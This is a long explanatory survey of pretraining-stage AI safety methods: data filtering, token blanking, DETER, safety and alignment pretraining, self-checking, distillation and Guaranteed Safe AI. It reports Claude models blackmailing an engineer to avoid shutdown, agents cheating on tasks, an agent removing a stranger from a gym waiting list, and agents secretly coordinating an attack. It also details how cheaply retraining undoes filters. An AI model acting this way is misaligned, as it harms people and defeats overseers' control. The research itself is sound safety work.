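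Their filter has two stages, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a short account of the same project. The first checks each document against a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the rest and rejects those that look dangerous. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips and used less than 1% as much computing as training, so even a developer in a hurry could use it.

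The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more terms. That removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. O'Brien and colleagues still saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. When the filtered models weren't given a list of possible answers, they did no better than chance on the bioweapons-related questions.

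The team then measured tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to undo a safeguard in a model whose weights an attacker holds. They retrained their models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had withheld. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps (adjustments of the weights), whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred. Even retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that teaches a model to scramble its processing of harmful text, while the filtered models learned nothing about the withheld subject from the same articles.

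Running 10,000 steps does not cost much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data could reverse this safeguard for less than $100. The data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and that collecting actually dangerous text would take rarer expertise.

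Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise fact comes from only a few documents, so deleting them removes it, while a model can produce abuse without any precise knowledge. Developers who want to change how a model behaves may do better to rewrite harmful text than to delete it.

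### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents is wasteful. A history of a port might contain one paragraph on how doctors treated cholera, and a developer who deletes the document to keep that medical knowledge out of the model also removes the rest of the history.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and passages instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. To label individual tokens, they used a tool that breaks an existing model's internal activity into recognisable features, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring tokens could then qualify on weaker evidence, so that the label covered all of "insert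 the catheter" rather than just "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to screen the whole corpus.

One version of token filtering leaves the medical words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a blank marker. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could remove as much medical ability as document filtering while doing less damage to ability in biology.

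Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. At the largest size, the model with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures measure how little the models learned in pretraining, and teaching them medicine afterwards was far easier than you would expect from the 7,000-fold difference.

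A model that lacks the removed knowledge might also fail to recognise a request it should refuse. Rathi and Radford gave all their largest models the same training to refuse medical questions. The model trained with blanked-out tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. An unfamiliar subject may be easy to recognise, but the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer who wanted to refuse questions about some withheld subjects and answer others would have trouble.

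### How much retraining restores the knowledge

Unlearning is an alternative to filtering in which the developer pretrains on everything and then tries to erase one subject from the model. A common method, RMU, trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject pushes its internal activity in a random direction. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 1.5 times as much medical text to undo document filtering as to undo RMU, and 13 times as much to undo token blanking.

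Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they ran one step in reverse on the most medical of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the correct next word less likely instead of more likely.

They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

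| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER required 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone, and its advantage grew with each increase in size. RMU added little at any size, even when applied to a filtered model. DETER barely affected general ability, though the largest model lost slightly more biology knowledge with it than with document filtering.

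The absolute amounts are small. Two million tokens is about as much text as 15 to 20 novels, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. DETER's lead over token filtering also depends on the test, and on medical exam questions it had disappeared by the end of the attack.

The two papers differ on how much harder token filtering makes recovery than document filtering does. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that recovery takes nearly nine times as much training, while Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of about two. The papers used different models and filter settings, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the ratios. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* aren't comparable with either paper's results, because O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and scored them on answering questions.

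### Protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use these models to design proteins, but someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. Developers usually release them with open weights and rely on filtering for safety. The makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known biological models, left large sets of viral data out of training.

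The researchers pretrained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Larger models therefore lost more from filtering, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

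The average hides large differences between viruses. Most of the loss was in the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. A developer who checked only the average could wrongly believe that a filter protected against influenza.

Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining data to recover, but Rathi and Radford found the opposite. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every protein model the same amount.

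Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so an attacker could easily find the data. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data, as well as filtering.

### Knowledge that reaches the model another way

A filter controls only what a model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and their filtered models did well when given the abstract containing each answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the papers.

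O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone whose model can look up dangerous information could look it up without the model. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it's less reassuring when an agent can read hundreds of papers, work out which methods fit together and troubleshoot a failed experiment. As agents do more of their own research, what they memorised in training will matter less.

A capable model may also work out what the filter removed, much as Li and colleagues' small model inferred harmful answers about invented drugs. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again in very large models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. The protein results are evidence against this, since those models needed data from a viral family to do well on it. The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, whereas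 Reflection's Beam has 501 billion, so published results don't yet show how well frontier models can recover filtered knowledge.

### Subjects with good and bad uses

When making a vaccine requires the same knowledge as making a virus more infectious, even a perfect classifier can't remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the useful knowledge. A narrow filter may leave a model with most of its dangerous ability, as in Anthropic's experiment, while a broad one makes the model worse at legitimate biology and chemistry. For a company competing to sell models to drug developers, that loss could matter much more than the cost of running the filter. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw to fix it takes the same skills as finding one to exploit.

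Developers of closed models can avoid this problem by pretraining on filtered data, releasing that model to the public, and training a second copy on the withheld material for vetted scientists. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a developer could do this without repeating pretraining. This also limits how well filtering protects open-weight models, because if the developer can restore the knowledge with little compute, a well-funded attacker who has the data probably can too.

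The developer must also choose which subjects to filter out before pretraining, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. A developer that filters too much can add the missing text later, but one that misses a subject must repeat pretraining to filter it out. This favors filtering too much at first, although a company that expects a rival's release within weeks may not want to start with a weaker model.

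Classifiers are also harder to use at the frontier. Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in labelling errors made their filter much less effective. They got good labels by using models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer building the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to label its data.

### What developers disclose

Several frontier developers report that they filter pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but note that none of them specifies what the company removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

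OpenAI has given the clearest account of removing a particular subject from training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the data for its open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI has been vaguer about its flagship models. In the GPT-5 system card, it described "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered data filtering in one sentence, which mentions only personal information as a target. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, adds that the company filtered its data "for quality and safety", but it names no dangerous subject and gives no amounts or test results.

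Anthropic published its filtering experiment in detail but describes the filtering of its products' training data in general terms. For example, it refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leaves unclear whether it removed weapons-related text.

Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that competition and worries about copyright keep companies from revealing more. Some secrecy also improves safety, because a list of deleted documents would show an attacker what to put back. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their list for a similar reason. But a developer could publish the subjects it filtered, the share of text it removed, and the model's test scores with and without the filter, and an attacker would learn very little.

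## Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

A model trained without any text about nerve agents can't explain how to make one, but it also hasn't learned to decline when someone asks. Some studies find that models pretrained only on harmless text handle harmful requests worse than models pretrained on some harmful text. Researchers have therefore tried changing what the pretraining text teaches about harmful subjects instead of leaving those subjects out. Their methods work well in small models, but the effects may not last through the heavy reinforcement learning that frontier models go through.

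### Rewriting the harmful parts of the web

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining data of SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, in several ways. They first had to find the harmful text, so they used 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 to train a small classifier that scores documents from 0 (harmless) to 5. A larger language model also scored the documents, and the team used the higher of the two scores to miss as little harmful text as possible.

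Another language model then rewrote documents that scored from 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens of new text.

The team turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. It also rewrote these dialogues as moral education articles, in the style of a blog or teaching website, so that the model would train on the same lessons outside a conversation.

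Finally, the team inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages and never in harmless ones. The model learned to predict the tag wherever text was turning harmful. A method called SafeBeam uses these predictions when the model writes a reply. It keeps several possible continuations and, at each step, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

All the models then received ordinary post-training, including examples of refusals, and afterwards almost never complied with openly harmful requests, whatever their pretraining. Differences appeared when the team trained them further on school mathematics problems, which can weaken shallow refusals. The table shows the attack success rate after this extra training, which is the share of attempts to draw harmful output that succeed. From the third row on, each row adds one change to the row above.

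| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education texts added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | 8.4% |

The tags produced the largest drop, 11.6 percentage points, followed by the rewritten text with 10.2. The refusal dialogues produced a drop of 8.5 points and the moral education texts 5.1, although Maini and colleagues describe moral education as the largest gain. Adding the changes in a different order might change these figures. Introducing the tags early did matter, because a model trained with them only in post-training ended up at about 30%.

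The second row is surprising because removing everything harmful made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model had never learned how to respond to such material. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Meta, makes a similar argument. Their method keeps the harmful opening of a document and teaches the model to continue it safely. A stronger, fully trained model rewrites the continuation and also judges the new model's own attempts, so reinforcement learning begins during pretraining. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this improved safety by 18.5% relative to standard pretraining.

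### When the safety texts should enter

Maini and colleagues used their safety texts from the first day of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers later tested whether that was the best time. They pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, introducing the safety texts at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60% or never. Until then, the models were trained only on harmless text.

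The best time to introduce the safety texts depended on how the model generated its replies. With the usual method, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining generally gave the safest models. The model that never got the safety texts was the least safe straight after pretraining, the same puzzling result as before. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning usually worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. But SafeBeam was much better at resisting attack wording found by software when the safety texts were introduced after 20% or 60%.

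Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has learned basic language and facts. Their experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity, because a model that starts safety training later also sees fewer safety texts. They reply that more safety text didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the results. Giving every model the same amount of safety text at different times would have been a cleaner test.

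The experiment also helps with a dispute over whether safety pretraining reduces a model's general ability. Maini and colleagues reported no loss. But *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, after the same post-training, SafeLM averaged 27% on four ability tests, while a standard model of the same design averaged 48%. On two of the tests, SafeLM did little better than guessing.

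The safety texts are probably not the main reason SafeLM is weak. All four models in the timing experiment were weak, including the one that never saw the safety texts. The one that saw the most had the highest average by a small margin. The standard model in the comparison had also learned from far more text than SafeLM. SafeLM's weakness still makes its safety scores harder to interpret, since a model may look safe partly because it can't write a useful answer to a harmful question.

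### Texts about how AI behaves

Those safety texts mostly deal with what people might ask a model to do. Pretraining data also includes a great deal of writing about AI itself, including science fiction and safety research in which AI systems lie, seek power or resist being switched off. A model that is told it's an AI assistant may use such texts as a guide to how to act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested it by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each.

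The models differed in their training text about AI. One got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the team had language models write millions of documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots, about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

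The team then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developer's goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations the team had drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| What the model read about AI | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
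|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, perhaps because many of the documents show an AI considering the harmful option and explaining why it won't take it. The textbook results matter because the model hadn't read documents written for those situations. But they are still a modest test of how well the training generalizes, since Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and choosing an answer is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

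The effect persisted after post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When a prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pretrained on ordinary text chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct later, which would fit the finding that models need some exposure to harm.

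The documents can also be added late. Tice and colleagues added the good examples to a model that had finished its ordinary pretraining, in a final stage that made up about 1% of the total. After post-training, this model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on ten times as many examples throughout. A developer could therefore use the method on an existing model without paying for another full pretraining run.

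The safety tax, meaning the capability, time or money given up for a safety measure, was small on average. Average scores on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the examples were included throughout training and to 47% when they were added late. Some tests showed larger losses. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, where guessing gives 50%, the score fell from 66% to 55% with examples throughout. Random variation between runs may explain part of this drop, but the team couldn't repeat the runs to check because each took about 20,000 hours of chip time.

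The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave much more widely.

### Teaching a model to check itself

Good examples can't cover everything a model may work out for itself. In work by Li and colleagues, a tiny model inferred how to hurt people from harmless facts about invented drugs. They propose Safety Reflection Pretraining, which splits the pretraining text into pieces of about 100 words and uses a small classifier to judge each one. After each piece, they insert a short note labelling it safe or naming the kind of harm. If the piece is unsafe, the text stops there. Post-training uses the same format, so the finished model checks its own reply as it writes and can stop partway through.

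In the experiment with invented drugs, after further harmless training, the filtered model answered 43% of the harmful questions, a model trained on rewritten text answered 62%, and the model that had learned to check itself answered 2%. Removing every mention of a harmful drug effect also brought the rate close to zero, but it cut accuracy on ordinary questions to 54%, compared with 75% for the self-checking model.

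They also pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real web text. After training on harmful questions and answers, the self-checking model complied with 7% of harmful requests. SafeLM complied with more than 75%, or more than 60% when it used SafeBeam. This comparison is less controlled than the experiment with invented drugs, which gives better evidence about the methods themselves, because SafeLM had different pretraining and post-training.

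Learning the habit early seems to help. The model trained on the notes in both pretraining and post-training caught 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for one trained on them only in post-training. Early training helped at every model size Li and colleagues tested, up to 4 billion parameters. However, with post-training alone, larger models learned to classify unsafe text much better than smaller ones, so early training may help frontier models less.

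The 7% figure also assumes the developer controls how customers train and run the model. The developer mixes about 30 safety examples into the customer's data and starts each reply with a marker that prompts the model to check itself. Without these two steps, the rate rose from 7% to 79.5%, and even after training on harmless data it rose from zero to about 21%. The method could therefore protect a hosted model that customers can customise, but not an open-weight one. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering resisted such retraining for much longer.

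### Passing safety on to another model

A developer may be able to get some of the benefit of safety pretraining without pretraining its main model again. Shang and colleagues used SafeLM as a teacher for student models that had ordinary pretraining. They used distillation, as Reflection did to merge Beam's two teachers. The student writes a reply, and at each word, training moves its probabilities for the next word closer to the teacher's.

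The student also trains on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't copy the teacher's weaknesses. The 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 48% on the ability tests, about the same as a similar model trained without the teacher. The table shows attack success rates after the students had trained on school mathematics.

| Student's parameters | Ordinary safety training | With SafeLM as teacher |
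|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| 3 billion | 18.7% | 11.6% |
| 8 billion | 16.7% | 11.9% |

SafeLM's own rate was only 0.8%, so much of its robustness didn't transfer. The two larger students belong to another model family that divides text into tokens differently, which makes the teacher's guidance harder to use. The transfer also depended on training the student on its own replies. When the small student was trained on SafeLM's replies instead, its rate was 15.5%, slightly worse than with ordinary safety training.

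The advantage shrank when the later training included harmful data. On a different set of dangerous questions, the small student's attack success rate was 51% when a tenth of that data was harmful, compared with 57% for the model given ordinary safety training. When a fifth or more was harmful, the two did about equally badly, while SafeLM remained much safer.

Shang and colleagues also tried to transfer ignorance, using a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the teacher. The student's score on questions related to bioweapons stayed near 32% after mathematics training, while an unlearning-treated model's score rose from 28% to 36%. They didn't retrain the student on biology papers, so the result doesn't show how well it would resist attempts to restore the knowledge.

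If the method works at larger scales, a company could build one small safety-pretrained model and use it to teach several large ones during post-training. That would take much less time than pretraining each large model again. But the largest student had 8 billion parameters, and SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher in the main experiments.

### Explaining why

Anthropic has tried related methods on its own commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigated why, in a fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut them down. Almost all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the test they acted as agents with access to email. The researchers think safety training had not taught the models how to act in this situation, so they behaved as pretraining had taught them an AI in such a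 story would.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar situations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%. Both sets showed the right action, so the reasoning accounted for most of the improvement.

An even better approach used situations quite unlike the test, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice based on Claude's constitution. Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of the improved test-like examples, both bringing the rate close to 1%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on cases like the test can also remove the visible symptom while leaving a problem that the test no longer detects.

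The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude revised each answer against the relevant part of the constitution before the team used it for training. Without this revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters before teaching them to hold conversations. In a separate experiment, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can change what a model learns afterwards. Two models with identical later alignment training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of good behaviour.

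Anthropic added these documents after the main pretraining run, but they resemble pretraining text and come before most of the training that shapes the assistant. Like that of the late examples in *Alignment Pretraining*, their effect suggests that a developer can change a model's expectations about AI without repeating pretraining.

### What remains after reinforcement learning

Tice and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which makes up a large part of a frontier model's training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, comes closer to frontier practice. OpenAI took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, its 2025 reasoning model, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI. A third copy received neither. All three then went through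 reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, but no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two copies that had read the documents usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the copy that hadn't. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about *badly* behaved AI did better. When the copies worked as agents and could break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming tasks, the three didn't differ significantly on average.

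Anthropic, by contrast, found that the benefits of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning, possibly because that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. Anthropic's documents also described the character it wanted Claude to have, whereas OpenAI's were about invented AI systems in general. The two companies' results agree on blackmail, which was one of Anthropic's main tests and one of the few on which OpenAI's good examples did clearly better than its bad ones.

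Anthropic's later experience is less encouraging. The company said in May that it had used these techniques in every commercial model since Claude Opus 4.5. If that includes Mythos 5, the techniques didn't stop it from attacking real targets in July. Kutasov and colleagues had already warned that their methods wouldn't prevent a model from learning to cheat on training tasks that reward cheating. In December, Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

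The small-model experiments are good evidence that pretraining text shapes a model's initial behaviour, and that this behaviour can persist through a modest amount of later training. Because frontier models are far larger and go through much more reinforcement learning, the experiments are weak evidence about them.

Teaching safe behaviour in pretraining probably matters most in situations that later training doesn't cover, as in Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail, and least when later training repeatedly rewards the opposite behaviour. A developer that teaches honesty in pretraining and then rewards a model for cheating on thousands of faulty programming tasks shouldn't expect the model to stay honest.

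OpenAI calls its results preliminary and says it may have used too few documents or the wrong kind. It chose to add the documents after pretraining because developers can try that more easily and are more likely to adopt it. Spreading them throughout pretraining might have a more lasting effect, but the company didn't test that.

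## How much of safety can be designed before a model exists

A developer who changes the pretraining data still gets an ordinary language model and has to find out what it can do. Some researchers want to decide what a system may do before training it, and to choose a design that keeps it within those limits. They argue that late fixes cost more, leave the cause of the problem in place, and are easy to skip under pressure. Decades of experience in software and aircraft engineering only partly support these three claims.

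### What software and aviation teach

The evidence is weak for the common textbook claim that a software defect costs up to 100 times as much to fix after release as during design. In 2016, Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects and found that delayed problems didn't consistently take more effort to resolve. Repairing an AI model late is expensive if it means repeating pretraining, but a developer can avoid that expense by adding a filter and leaving the model as it is. The cost of late repairs therefore isn't enough by itself to make developers start safety work early.

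The claim about causes has better support. Many security flaws come from languages such as C, in which a programmer's mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite a computer's memory. Software companies patched these memory errors one at a time for decades. Google then began writing new Android code in languages that prevent most of them, and by its own count the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. In April 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners abroad urged manufacturers to make products "secure by design" instead of relying on customers to keep installing patches. This approach works because security engineers know which kind of error to eliminate. AI developers have no training method that rules out deception the way a programming language can rule out a memory error.

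Companies do also skip late fixes. In 2017, attackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, using a flaw for which a patch had been available for two months. But competitive pressure can also harm early design work. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashes killed 346 people, and a US House committee later named the pressure to compete with Airbus as a factor.

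Boeing had to get the 737 MAX's design approved before selling it, and regulators missed the danger. But after the second crash, American regulators were able to ground the aircraft for 20 months. Aviation's good safety record probably owes as much to that power as to early design. Andrew Forde of KPMG Canada makes a similar point in Patriquin (2026), *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. He says people trust a bridge because engineers take responsibility for the design, inspectors check the structure, and a serious mistake can end an engineer's career. He sees nothing comparable for AI so far.

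### Where the comparison fails

Aircraft engineers can calculate the load on a wing before anyone makes it, and they don't have to worry that the finished aircraft will have abilities they didn't design. They also know which parts can fail and roughly how often, so regulators can expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours.

A frontier model has no such list of parts, and its uses are open-ended. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that frontier AI, unlike a conventional tool, can serve many purposes and that its full potential is still unclear. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* quotes a similar admission from OpenAI: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviours that emerge."

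*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The paper uses this history to argue that AI needs theory as well as testing. The same history also supports the view that some safety work has to wait until a model exists, because engineers developed their theory partly by studying collapsed bridges.

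### Whether safety research needs capable models

Even specialists in early design have trouble predicting what models will be able to do. David Dalrymple planned a British research programme on AI with mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. The programme's original plan was to fund specialised AI that could use its tools, but this was dropped because ordinary models were likely to learn to use them anyway.

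Harm also depends on where people use a model. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. The same model would have done no damage on a website with a proper check, and its developer couldn't have inspected every booking system beforehand.

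Amodei objects to designing everything in advance because researchers need something to study, so he thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. He compares studying the alignment risks of that year's models, which could neither act coherently as agents nor carry out serious deception, to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to test and worked mostly on theory and toy problems. The events of 2026 support him to some extent, since it's hard to see how anyone could have learned from a 2023 chatbot that hundreds of agents would set up a secret message board and plan an attack together.

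But experiments on models are only one kind of safety work, and other kinds can be done without a frontier model. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause so that laboratories and experts could develop safety protocols, as Patriquin recalls. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists philosophy, training new researchers and deliberation about policy among the things a pause would allow.

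The failures of 2026 also show that many safeguards could have been ready in advance. Lu and Bengio sort the summer's incidents and the gym case into ten kinds of failure, two mainly in the model, five in the system around it and three in both. The five system failures include weak passwords, missing permission checks, leaky test environments and poor monitoring, which security engineers understood long before 2023. Institutions also take time to build, and outside evaluators still lack the staff to test every important model.

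Amodei's view of alignment experiments is therefore well supported, but he underrates what people could have done about containment, standards and inspection. That doesn't prove a six-month pause would have worked. The time was short, and companies might have spent it preparing their next models.

The dispute also bears on how useful extra time would be now. Amodei thinks that another year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that nobody is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right, researchers had even more reason to start early on work that didn't depend on capable models.

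### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to meet a standard at least as strict as the one for aircraft. They argue that testing alone can't achieve this. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely may become less safe if other drivers start driving more aggressively around it.

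The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least checks a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For software that balances a power grid, the world model would describe how supply, demand and equipment respond to each command. The specification might require the probability of a blackout to stay below one in a million per year. Finding a proof that a neural network stays within such a limit can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. An untrusted AI could therefore search for the proof, and a small, trusted program could check it.

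The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs the main programme of this kind, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which lets a system act when its proof passes the check. In May 2026, the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on such a requirement had become less likely. The agency has moved £18 million from training AI to building proof tools, and will apply them first to cybersecurity.

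The tools for proving things about ordinary software have improved quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes an AI agent from the company Harmonic that fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original.

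These results make it more realistic to put AI inside secure software. A proof that a sandbox has no way out would have been valuable in July 2026. But the results are guarantees about programs and don't limit what a frontier model will try to do.

The main objection is that a proof is only as reliable as its specification and world model. If the grid's world model leaves out the possibility that an attacker will send false sensor readings, such an attack could cause a blackout even if the proof is valid. A general assistant is much harder to specify than a grid. Someone would have to define harm precisely enough to settle whether it includes losing a place in a gym class, and causation precisely enough to decide when the assistant is responsible. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that these problems are not easy, and suggest using several specifications at once and making the world model deliberately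 pessimistic.

Ammann expects the problem to matter more as AI takes over the proving, because people will then have to trust the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that help people examine these by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. The approach looks most promising for systems like a grid controller, where engineers can already define a failure, and least promising for the general-purpose agents that frontier developers compete to sell.

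### Scientist AI

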